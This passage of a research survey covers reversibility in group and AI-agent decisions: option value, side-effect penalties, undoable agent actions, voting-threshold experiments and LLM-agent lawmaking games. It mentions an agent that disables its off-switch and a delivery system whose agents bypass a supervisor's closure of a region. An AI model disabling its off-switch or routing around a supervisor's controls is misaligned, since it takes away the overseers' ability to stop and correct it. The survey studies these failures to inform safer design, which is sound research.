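A rule that demands four votes for irreversible steps sorts decisions into two groups, but most fall somewhere in between. To say how reversible a decision is, the firms need to know what they can restore, who can restore it, what it costs and how long the chance lasts. Suppose the warehouse agents make these four decisions:

| Decision | What the firms can restore | Who can restore it | Cost | Until when |
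|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move deliveries to the morning | The old timetable, but not deliveries already missed | Any agent | A few minutes' work | Any time |
| Cancel the cleaning contract | The contract on its old terms | The agents, by withdrawing notice | A small fee | The end of the notice period |
| Sell the forklift | A similar forklift | Whoever controls the budget | The gap between the buying and selling price | While similar ones are on sale |
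| Send a rival the customer list | Nothing | Nobody | – | Never |

These answers can change after the vote. The old timetable is easy to bring back until customers rearrange their work around the new one.

### The value of waiting and the value of an undo

Suppose a step has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 8. The firms can act at once, or give up 1 point to wait until they know the outcome. They may also be able to act at once and, if the step goes badly, give up 2 points to undo it and cancel the loss.

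| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no undo | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 | 2.8 |
| Wait, then act only if the news is good | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5.0 |
| Act now and undo the step if it goes badly | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 | 5.2 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the step immediately, because 2.8 is above zero. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry in the same year, showed that such a test leaves out the expected gain from delaying a decision to learn more, which economists call quasi-option value. Here it is 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 points. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through the usual example, a forest that a government could clear for farming. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but nobody yet knows whether the forest contains valuable genetic information.

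Being able to undo the step is slightly better than waiting because the firms lose points by undoing it only when it goes badly, whereas they always lose points by delaying. It remains better as long as undoing the step loses them less than 2.5 points. But they must still be able to undo it when the bad news arrives. If they can undo the step for only a month, and problems appear within that month only half the time, acting now is worth 4 points and waiting is better. About 92% of failures would have to appear within the undo period for acting now to match the value of waiting.

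Waiting is useful only if the firms learn something from it. If they would know no more afterwards, waiting and then acting is worth 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 points. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 article by Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone acts. Sometimes a group can learn only by trying, and then being able to undo a decision is much more valuable than delaying it. Strulovici's voters, for example, had to adopt a new arrangement to find out whom it suited.

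There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about improving the water in an Iowa lake priced the loss of a year's chance to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

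### Early measures from AI research

AI researchers began studying reversibility because an agent may do lasting damage while pursuing a goal its designers specified badly. The two best-known measures, from 2018 and 2019, come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Both subtract a penalty from that reward when the agent closes off future possibilities.

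Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on how many states of the world the agent can still reach. Let *R*(*x*, *s*) be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. The penalty is the average, over every state *s*, of

max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0).

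For example, suppose the agent could reach all ten possible layouts of the warehouse if it did nothing. If demolishing the loading dock rules out four of them, the penalty is 0.4, while removing a wall that rules out only one carries a penalty of 0.1. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has to do some lasting damage has no reason to keep it small.

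An agent under this penalty can still take irreversible actions if the reward is large enough. For example, an agent asked to make an omelette can break eggs, but it should walk around a vase if the detour loses little reward.

The choice of baseline causes trouble here too. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop changes made by others. In one test, an agent took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

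A similar step-by-step baseline failed in the ratification example, where the principals approved every motion. The baseline works better in a penalty because the penalties accumulate across steps. An agent that rules out one layout at each of four steps is penalized 0.1 four times, whereas a majority vote does not add up the losses.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the goals an agent can achieve rather than in the states it can reach. The designers choose a set of extra goals, and the penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the agent could score 6, 5 and 4 on three extra goals if it left the dock alone, and 3, 7 and 4 if it demolished it. The changes of 3, 2 and 0 add up to 5. Dividing by the original total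 of 15 gives a penalty of one third, which the designers multiply by a number that sets how cautious the agent should be.

Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything. In tests on small grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. But an agent using the simplest version of the method still disabled its off-switch, because that version measured only one step ahead and missed most of the effect.

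Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that their exact measure, which compares every pair of states, was impractical for anything more complex than these grids. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposed having the agent instead learn from experience how reversible each change is. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation scales to complex environments. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers.

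These measures protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, and this is the more serious limitation for the warehouse. An agent that moves everyone's goods into a store that only it can open may lose none of its options, while the other four firms lose many of theirs.

### Sorting an agent's actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, take a more practical approach. They consider a language-model agent that sends messages, edits files and makes bookings, and whose user changes the instructions partway through the task. How well the agent can adapt depends on what it has already done. They put each action into one of four classes:

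| Class | Meaning | Example | Cost if it conflicts with the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It changes nothing in the outside world | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action exactly undoes it | Creating a file, then deleting it | Usually small |
| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction | Always some |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists at a reasonable price | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully meet the new instructions |

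A better planner cannot avoid the losses in the last two rows once the agent has acted. It can only delay the actions that cause them, or use tools that can undo those actions. Operators can already buy or build software that rolls back some kinds of agent action.

The reversibility ratio is the share of the tools available for a task that are read-only or reversible. An agent with three read-only, three reversible, one compensable and one irreversible tool has a ratio of 6/8, or 0.75.

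Zhai and colleagues claim that an agent taking *n* actions should then expect at least (1 − 0.75) × *n* of them to have unavoidable costs. That would follow if the agent used every tool equally often, but it may use some more than others. An agent that reads 19 files and makes one payment has taken one action with unavoidable costs, whereas the formula predicts at least five. The ratio also doesn't account for size, so a payment of $1 counts as much as one of $1 million. It is more useful for comparing sets of tools than for judging a particular sequence of decisions.

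When instructions change, their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, and plans again from there. They tested it on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, with 1,008 runs using DeepSeek-V3. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 5. The method scored 3.07 on average, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Agents that carried on with the new instructions without undoing anything scored 2.78. The method discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, against 11.41 for a full restart. The tools were simulated, so the tests did not measure how often a real supplier or bank would cooperate with an undo.

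A single user who goes back to an earlier point discards only their own work, but in a group the later steps may belong to someone else. If the warehouse firms return to the point just before motion 2, they also lose motions 3, 4 and 5, some of which may be unrelated to the problem.

### Who holds the right to undo

Making every decision perfectly reversible would not help the warehouse firms if each reversal needed a majority. The three firms that gain from a motion would outvote the two that want to undo it, as happens with separate expiry dates.

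Suppose instead that any two firms can undo a motion. Firms 4 and 5 undo motion 1, and other pairs undo the remaining motions. Firms would also use this right to undo the motion that gives three firms 3 points each and takes 1 from each of the other two. In both cases, the result is the same as under a four-of-five rule, because a motion survives only if at least four firms are content with it. A right to undo is therefore a vote threshold that applies after the decision rather than before it. Its advantage is that the firms can see how a motion turns out before they decide whether to undo it.

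Who bears the loss when a step goes wrong also matters. If the whole loss of 8 points in the earlier example falls on firm 5, the other four have no reason to spend anything on undoing the step. The firm that bears the loss needs either the right to undo the step or a claim to compensation.

### When undoing single actions is not enough

A group of agents can also acquire an ability that does not depend on any one decision. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a delivery system in which planning agents issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles and repair agents fix broken communication links. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can stop deliveries to one region by withholding its routes while deliveries continue everywhere else.

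Over time, the checkers begin to store verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. Deliveries speed up, and every agent stays within its role. But the next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker sends a stored route over a repaired link to a dispatcher, and the vehicle enters the region. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but this no longer keeps vehicles out, because stored routes now maintain the ability that new routes helped create.

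Han and Boyle therefore define reversibility by what the supervisor can still prevent. They set a risk ceiling, the highest acceptable chance that the forbidden effect still occurs, and a service floor, the least useful work that must continue. A system remains reversible as long as at least one action open to the supervisor satisfies both. Suppose the ceiling is 1% and the floor is 80% of other deliveries:

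| Way of closing the region | Chance that a vehicle still gets in | Other deliveries that continue | Satisfies both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after they learn | 30% | 95% | No |
| Require a current permit for each dispatch | 0.8% | 85% | Yes |
| Shut down the whole system | 0% | 0% | No |

The revocability frontier is the lowest risk the supervisor can achieve at each level of service. In this example, without the permit check, learning raises that risk from 0.5% to 30% if the supervisor wants to keep most deliveries running. The change shows up only when someone tries to close a region. Ordinary performance figures would not reveal it, because deliveries look just as good with or without the check.

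Han and Boyle propose a handoff as the remedy. Before the old control stops working, the operators test a new one, transfer any restrictions already in force and only then retire the old one. They also suggest separating the right to restrict from the right to restore. A supervisor could stop deliveries immediately on weak evidence and face a review afterwards, but restarting them would require new evidence and independent approval. This makes stopping quick but slows recovery from false alarms.

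Han and Boyle offer a research agenda and have not yet tested it. They admit that the permit check is easy to add once the bypass is known, but that spotting the bypass beforehand is hard. They also assume a supervisor with authority over the whole system. When agents belong to several organisations, nobody controls every stored copy or every route to action, and Han and Boyle do not resolve how partial controls could combine to control the whole system. The five firms would have to agree on the risk ceiling and service floor themselves. If three votes can set them, three firms can accept a risk that falls mainly on the other two.

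### Contributions that nobody can withdraw

Being able to undo a decision can do harm as well as good, as Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014) find in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*. In their model, each member of a group repeatedly divides their income between their own consumption and a lasting public good, such as a bridge or a shared fund. Members decide separately, without voting. If they can take contributions back, the group can settle at many different levels of the public good, including very low ones. If they cannot, and the good hardly wears out, the group can settle at only one level. *The Free Rider Problem* (2012), the working paper behind the article, shows that this is the highest level possible when members can withdraw contributions.

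Suppose the five firms build up a shared stock of spare parts that barely deteriorate. Adding a part costs a firm 1 point, and one more part brings every firm 10/*S* points a year, where *S* is the number of parts already in stock. Each firm values next year's points at 0.9 of this year's. The model then gives these results:

| Arrangement | Parts in stock |
|---|---|
| The firms maximise their combined benefit | 500 |
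| Nobody can withdraw parts | 100 |
| Any firm can withdraw parts | Anywhere from 12 to 100 |

At the bottom of the range, each firm expects all five to withdraw anything extra next year and share it equally. A part that costs a firm 1 point would return only 0.2 points to it next year, worth 0.18 now. The firm therefore stops contributing once another part would bring less than 0.82 points this year, which happens at about 12 parts. If nobody can withdraw, the part stays in stock and its long-run benefit is worth ten times its benefit in a single year, so the firms keep contributing up to 100 parts.

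In most of these outcomes, no firm ever takes anything out. The stock grows until the firms stop adding to it, and the mere possibility of withdrawal keeps it small. Even when contributions are binding, the stock stays far below 500, because each firm ignores the value of its parts to the others. For a good that wears out at a given rate, the highest level the group can sustain approaches the efficient level as its members become more patient. The three economists have since tested the model with people in a laboratory.

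This result is consistent with the night patrol example because the firms fear different things. Firm A needed an expiry date before it could safely agree, because it feared being stuck with a decision that had turned bad. A firm that adds parts to a shared stock fears that the others will take them, and a ban on withdrawals removes that fear.

Whether a step should be reversible depends on how likely it is to be a mistake and how much the right to withdraw discourages others from contributing. Suppose the earlier step with a 60% chance of success goes ahead only if a second firm contributes. That firm will certainly contribute if nobody can withdraw, but only with probability *q* if anyone can. The irrevocable version is worth 2.8 points and the version with an undo is worth 5.2 × *q*, so the irrevocable version is better when *q* is below about 54%. If the step has a 90% chance of success,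 the values become 8.2 and 8.8 × *q*, and the threshold rises to about 93%. Binding contributions therefore suit familiar projects that need many contributors, while an undo is worth more for uncertain steps that a few agents can take alone.

The firms may be able to get some of both benefits by banning individual withdrawals but allowing a vote to close the stock. But if three firms could close it and divide the parts equally, a firm that had contributed heavily would have the same reason as before to hold back. Giving each firm back what it put in would remove most of that risk.

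## Laboratory experiments with human committees

The model of the shared stock predicts that people will build up more of a lasting public good when nobody can take contributions back. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) tested this prediction with 129 students at Caltech and Columbia University.

### Contributions that people can take back

The students played in groups of three or five. In each round, every member received 20 units (16 in groups of five) and chose how much to keep and how much to put into a shared project. The project kept its full size from one round to the next. Each round it paid every member four times the square root of its size, so a project of 100 units paid everyone 40. After each round the experimenters rolled a die, which gave the game a one-in-four chance of ending. Each student played ten games, with new groups each time.

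In half of the sessions, each member could also withdraw up to an equal share of the project. In the other half, nobody could withdraw anything.

| Group size | Withdrawals | Median project in rounds 9–11 | Prediction | Best possible after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Allowed | 16 | 7 | 576 |
| 5 | Allowed | 26 | 6 | 800 |
| 3 | Banned | 306 | 44 | 576 |
| 5 | Banned | 350 | 42 | 800 |

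The ban on withdrawals had a larger effect than the model predicted. The students' median contributions in the first round were 10 to 15 units, while the model predicted fewer than 4. Where students could withdraw, about a third of all decisions were withdrawals. Under the ban, the early contributions stayed in the project and the students kept adding to them. Few games reached rounds 9 to 11, so the two medians for groups that could withdraw are based on only 17 and 15 observations. But the ban made a statistically clear difference in each of the first ten rounds.

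There was a good theoretical reason to expect the opposite, because members who can withdraw can punish anyone who stops contributing by running the project down. With this threat, a group of three could in principle have sustained a project of about 520 units, but the students did not. Battaglini and colleagues also ran a one-round version in which the payoffs already included the value of later rounds, so members could not punish anyone later. At many project sizes, average contributions were the same as in the full game.

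They mention a related experiment by Emanuel Vespa in which people shared a resource. It suggests cooperation may be possible when people choose between two actions but not when they have three. People voting yes or no on motions might therefore cooperate better than people choosing an amount, though Vespa's participants did not vote.

The project in the 2016 experiment was always worth having, so the students never needed to undo a mistake. The results show how much a right to withdraw can discourage contributions, but not how much the right is worth when a decision turns out badly. Each member also decided alone whether to withdraw.

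### Voting thresholds and long-term investment

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), in *Legislative Bargaining and the Dynamics of Public Investment*, gave committees control of a similar project. They recruited 90 Caltech students and put them in committees of five. Each committee had 20 units to divide in each round. Every member proposed how much to put into the project, or take out of it, and how much to pay each member. The computer then picked one proposal at random. Depending on the session, the proposal needed three votes to pass, needed all five, or took effect without a vote. If it failed, each member received 4 units and the project stayed the same size.

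The project paid each member twice the square root of its size in every round, and the game again had a one-in-four chance of ending after each round. If the project had reached 30 units, one more unit would pay each member about 0.18 units more per round. Over the four rounds a game lasts on average, the five members would together get back about 3.7 units.

But a proposer who needs only three votes has no reason to count what the other two members would gain. For the three who matter, the extra unit pays 0.55 this round. If the game continues, the committee can take the unit out again and spend it, which is worth another 0.45 to the three of them on average. The total is 1 unit, which is what they would get by simply sharing the unit out now. A majority should therefore stop investing at about 30 units. In general, if a proposal needs *q* votes out of five, the model puts the project's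 final size at

(5 ÷ (5/*q* − 0.75))².

This gives 1.4 units when one member decides alone, 30 under simple majority and 400 under unanimity. The best size for the group is also 400. A four-of-five rule would give 100, but the experiment did not include one.

The medians below come from the working-paper version. The published article has more data from the majority sessions, so its figures may differ slightly.

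| Votes needed | Median project after ten rounds | Prediction after ten rounds | Best possible after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 12.5 | 1.4 | 200 |
| Three of five | 30.3 | 29.8 | 200 |
| Five of five | 63.1 | 72 | 200 |

Results under simple majority were very close to the prediction, although a game had only about a 7.5% chance of reaching round ten. The gap between majority and unanimity was statistically clear only in the first six rounds, because few majority games lasted longer.

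Most committees started by putting all or nearly all of their 20 units into the project. Majority committees then began to take units out. They passed 59% of the proposals to shrink the project, while committees that needed unanimity passed only 19%. The unanimity rule thus prevented some of the withdrawals that a ban would have prevented entirely. In one group without voting, the members built the project up to 80 units over four rounds, and a single proposer then emptied it in the fifth.

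Unanimity also spread the money more evenly. When majority committees paid their members, 80% of the payments went to the proposer and two others. Under unanimity, the proposer got 23% and the worst-paid member 19%. But 31% of proposals failed under unanimity, compared with 16% under majority, and after the second round the unanimity committee typically invested nothing. It finished with less than a third of what it could have had.

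A failed proposal did little harm in this game because everyone still received 4 units. If failure had meant losing the warehouse lease, for example, members who refused to agree would have had more to lose, and unanimity might have looked worse.

The students did consider the future when they voted, supporting proposals that raised their expected earnings over the rest of the game. A correction to the article reduced the estimate of this effect under unanimity to about a quarter of the working paper's figure but did not change the investment results.

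Later experiments had similar results. In *The Political Economy of Public Debt*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) let a legislature borrow in the first of two periods, and found that higher voting thresholds led to more public investment and less debt. In *Static and Dynamic Underinvestment*, Agranov, Fréchette and colleagues (2016) used another two-period design to separate the waste that would occur in a single vote from the waste that occurs because the first period's vote affects the second period. Thomas Palfrey is an author of all these studies, so they are not fully independent checks on one another.

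The experiment supports the explanation of why the warehouse firms pass the five motions better than it supports any particular threshold. Majority committees, like the firms, neglected the members whose votes they did not need. But the committees invested too little in something everyone wanted, whereas the firms approve too many motions that harm some of them. No committee in the experiment could have ended up worse off than it started.

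### The price of consent

Groups take longer to agree when more votes are required. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) measured this delay with 48 Oxford students who bargained over £20 in groups of three. Half the groups needed two votes to agree on a division, and half needed all three. Each time a proposal failed, the pot shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Each student played 15 games, always in a new group, and the experimenters paid them for one game chosen at random.

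In theory, there should be no delay under either rule. A member who rejects an offer can expect a third of a pot that is 10% smaller, or 30% of the original, so the first proposer should offer just enough to beat that. In practice, 87% of first-round proposals had enough votes under majority and 70% under unanimity. Each first-round failure cost the group £2, so the average loss was 26p under majority and 60p under unanimity, a difference of less than 2% of the pot.

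In return, unanimity gave members considerable protection. By the last ten games, more than three quarters of proposals under majority rule left one member with nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave all three members at least 30%.

Unanimity would cause some extra delay even if nobody behaved differently, because it needs one more person to agree. But Miller and Vanberg found that individuals were also harder to satisfy under unanimity. Students accepted about 90% of offers above 31% of the pot under both rules, but when an offer was exactly what they should accept in theory, they rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. This is probably because someone who refuses an offer under majority rule may be left out of the next deal, while someone with a veto cannot be.

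Students with a veto gained very little by holding out. In the 22 cases where one of them rejected a proposal that counted, the average offer to that student was 28% of £20, or £5.60. The next offer averaged 32% of the remaining £18, or £5.76, so the student gained an average of 16p while the group lost £2.

How long people hold out also depends on how much they lose by waiting. In an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, groups of three using majority rule passed 89% of first-round proposals when a rejection halved the pot and 72% when it removed only 5%. The groups facing the larger loss still wasted more on average, about 5.5% of the pot compared with 1.4%. A rule that requires more consent therefore wastes the least when the group loses little by going another round.

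In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimity to become especially slow as groups grew. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups, and that unanimity was slower than majority rule in both small and large groups. Contrary to that expectation, unanimity added no more delay in large groups than in small ones.

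The students in the 2013 experiment could not talk to each other, which removes much of what slows down real negotiations. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, participants could talk before anyone made a proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without a proposal. Groups that needed unanimity still talked for longer.

Delay is always a loss in these experiments, because the pot never grows. If the pot might grow, agreeing quickly can be a mistake. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* distinguishes agreeing too soon from waiting for no reason, and cites theoretical work by Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo showing that majority rule is prone to agreement that comes too soon. Three members who can divide the pot today may not want to wait for a larger one if they could be left out of the later agreement. The risk of agreeing too soon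 matters most for irreversible steps, where the theoretical case for a higher threshold rests partly on the value of waiting.

### Deciding the total before the parts

A group that fixes its total budget before voting on individual items has committed to part of a plan. John Ferejohn and Keith Krehbiel showed in 1987 that this does not necessarily keep spending down, though people often assume it does.

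Suppose three firms decide by majority how much to spend on repairs and how much on security. Each firm's loss on each item is the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount it wants. When the firms vote on a single amount, the middle of their three preferred amounts wins.

| What firms 1, 2 and 3 want for repairs | What they want for security | Total if they vote on each item | Total if they fix it first |
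|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 10 | 0, 10, 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 |

In the first row, two firms want to spend 10 on repairs and two want to spend 10 on security, so separate votes produce a total of 20. But only firm 3 wants to spend that much. Firms 1 and 2 each want a total of 10, so fixing the total first halves the budget. In the second row, separate votes reject both items. Firms 1 and 2 still each want a total of 10, so fixing the total first raises the budget from 0 to 10.

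*Budget Processes* (Ehrhart, Gardner and colleagues, 2006) compared the two procedures in the laboratory, and the results strongly supported this kind of theory. An earlier version reports 128 voting experiments in which the theory accounted well for both individual participants' choices and the groups' decisions. Fixing the total first can therefore change the result predictably, but anyone hoping to limit spending has to know what the voters want.

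This is the closest these experiments come to testing plan commitment, but it is not a close test, because a committee that has fixed its total has not decided what to spend it on. In the warehouse, a first vote on how many motions to pass would help if the five firms did not know which motions would follow, because they would all vote for none. If they did know, they would again be choosing among particular plans, which creates cycles.

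### Expiry and review

Laboratory tests of sunset clauses are hard to find. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) noted a shortage of empirical studies of any kind on temporary laws, despite growing theoretical interest in them.

The voting experiment on long-term investment included a form of expiry. Payments to members lasted for one round, after which the fallback was again an equal split, while the project carried over. Every session used this rule, so the experiment could not measure its effect. None of the committees described above had to renew earlier decisions as a block, and none voted on whether to keep the accumulated result.

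Some experiments come close to the warehouse's sequence of separate motions. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, studied committees whose members have a fixed stock of votes to spread over a series of yes-or-no decisions. Members therefore have a reason to save votes for the decisions that matter most to them, whereas simple majority voting ignores how much each decision matters to a member. Suppose each warehouse firm had five votes and cast two against each of the two motions that hurt it, leaving one for a motion it liked. If the firms spread those last votes evenly, every motion would lose by four votes to one. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied what happens when someone controls the order of voting. That study used a simpler version of storable votes, in which members have one ordinary vote on each proposal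 and a single bonus vote.

Experimenters could test ratification directly with little more than the warehouse table. They could pay five people according to their running totals, have some groups vote only on the five motions, and have other groups also take a final vote between the result and the starting point. In a second version, each person could vote on someone else's behalf. The students in the bargaining and investment experiments were deciding about their own money, usually less than $50, and didn't have to answer to anyone for refusing a deal.

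## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Student committees are slow and expensive to run, whereas an experimenter can put the same motion to language-model agents thousands of times, changing one line of the ballot each time. Rehm (2026) did this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* with agents that write their own laws, vote on them and are then governed by them.

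### A fishery that makes its own laws

In Rehm's game, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave in the lake double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that catches too little uses its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. The game has three versions:

| Version | Final capacity of the lake | Catch the lake can sustain | What five agents need |
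|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| No slack | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

In the second version, all five can survive only if they save some of the early surplus. In the third, the lake can feed only four.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the fishery. The game runs each proposed law on a copy of the current state. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and vote by simple majority. A law that passes runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it, so earlier votes set the status quo for later ones.

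Rehm used eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two Qwen 3.5 models and two from Mistral. Each model played all five agents in its own games, with five runs of each version. A run counted as a success if it reached round 12 and no agent starved, even if the group had removed some members.

Under abundance, 30 of 40 groups that could make laws succeeded (75.0%), and 21 of 40 groups that could not (52.5%). This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = .035) but not after correction for the six comparisons made (p = .211), so it could easily be chance. In the version with no slack, 5% of groups succeeded with or without lawmaking. Under scarcity, one group in 40 succeeded with lawmaking and none succeeded without it.

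The agents readily proposed laws that would reduce demand on the lake. Across the three versions, 17% of their 2,171 proposals would have removed at least one agent immediately, but only 1.6% of these removal proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. Many of the removal proposals were also too drastic. Under scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that listed agents for immediate removal would have removed two or more, often including the agent that wrote the bill, and only one of those 91 passed.

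When one agent could pass laws without a vote, 15% of groups survived scarcity, which was not a statistically clear improvement. A shared treasury of 100 units raised survival to 27.5%, as did letting the models reason at length before they answered. All 11 groups that survived in the reasoning version had removed members, whereas ten of the 11 that survived with a treasury kept all five. The treasury let groups compensate agents who would otherwise have lost out.

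### What a preview leaves out

Agents were more willing to pass a removal law if it would take effect only under some future condition. The preview of such a law listed nobody for removal. One group of Qwen agents passed a law by five votes to nil after the preview showed all five staying in the game, and two rounds later the law removed four of them.

To test the effect of the preview, Rehm took a law from one of the games and put versions of it to voters 2,400 times. The law limits catches when the stock of fish falls to a threshold, and then removes any agent that cannot meet its needs. If the threshold is just above the current stock, the law removes an agent at once and the preview shows that agent's name. If the threshold is 10, nothing happens yet and the preview is blank.

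| What voters were deciding on | Approval |
|---|---|
| Removal now, with the agent's name in the preview | 8.3% |
| Removal if the stock falls to 10, with a blank preview | 54.7% |
| Removal if the stock falls to 10, with a line saying who would go | 32.6% |
| Help for the same agent now, instead of removal | 60.1% |
| Help for the same agent if the stock falls to 10 | 63.0% |

Two thirds of the voters who saw the one-sentence summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had not overlooked it. When voters saw the full program instead, approval fell to 4.2% for the immediate version and 35.4% for the deferred one, but the gap remained.

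Part of the gap may be reasonable, because a crisis that triggers the law may never come. Of the 66 deferred removal laws that agents passed in the full games, only 24 were in runs that later removed anyone, compared with 28 of the 31 laws whose preview named someone. But this cannot explain why approval of the same law fell from 54.7% to 32.6% when the ballot included a true sentence saying who would be removed.

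A follow-up found that naming an agent on the ballot mainly changed the votes of agents who saw their own name. Approval of a deferred removal fell from 54% to 15% when the ballot named the voter, but only from 56% to 51% when it named someone else, a drop too small to be statistically reliable. Models differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal on all 60 ballots and approved the deferred one on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly all of both.

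This kind of preview shows only what a law does under current conditions. Suppose a sixth warehouse motion says that whenever the building is 95% full, the firm with the least stock loses its loading bay. If the building is half empty, the preview shows no effect. The danger may also go unnoticed in a ratification vote a month later, because no firm is yet worse off than at the baseline. The guarantee from a final vote therefore covers only losses that appear in the comparison.

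The firms could test every rule in force against several imagined futures, such as a full building or a lost customer, and tell each voter the worst result for its own principal. Rehm points out that laws written as programs can be tested this way. Someone would still have to choose the futures. In the experiment, stating the consequence plainly closed less than half of the gap.

The wording around a motion can matter as much as the preview. In another test, voters considered a law that would remove them from a fishery that could not feed everyone. With no added text, 34% of votes were in favour, compared with 91% when the ballot opened with a note about duty to the community and 2.5% when it opened with a note about looking after oneself. The first note also promised a reward for sacrifice, so it changed more than the tone. In a test on one Qwen model, a fake official correction falsely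 claimed that fish were scarce and that the victim had agreed to go. It raised approval from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40.

### Majority, unanimity and compromises that nobody proposed

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared voting rules among three representatives, all played by GPT-4.1 and each told to get the most for its own group. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted and only one of the eight available plans would leave every group better off than no deal. One representative made an opening offer, the other two made counteroffers, and the first then made a final offer, which all three voted on. Each game had two final votes under each rule, one where the proposer saw the others' messages and one where it did not.

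| Votes needed | Deals passed | Deals that harmed one group | Deals that helped all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 15 of 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Three of three | 2 of 24 | 0 | 2 |

Unanimity prevented every harmful deal, but in 22 of 24 cases the groups reached no deal, even though a deal that would have helped all three was available. Proposals failed far less often under unanimity in Miller and Vanberg's student groups, but those students could divide the money freely and try again. The representatives here had a fixed list of plans and a single final vote.

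Most of the good deals failed because nobody proposed them. Under unanimity, the two representatives who made counteroffers never once suggested the plan that would help everyone. To study this more closely, Ali ran 60 simpler games with Qwen3-Next-80B, again requiring unanimity. In one of them the plans paid the groups as follows:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group | Groups that gain |
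|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the second representative asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| B, which the proposer put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| C, no deal | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| D | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The second representative vetoed plan B, so the proposer's group got 41 points. It would have got 57 under plan D, which was also better than no deal for the other two.

In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan asked for one that would help everyone, but only six games ended in such a deal. When the proposer could also see the last column of the table, 31 of 60 games did, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19 to 58). Both versions included a reminder that the proposer needed all three votes.

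Two of the four plans helped everyone, so even with the aid, the proposer did only about as well as choosing at random. Guaranteeing a vote on each member's request would be a simpler remedy and would have put a plan that helped everyone on the ballot in all 60 games, but Ali did not test this rule. If several requests could pass, the order of voting would also matter.

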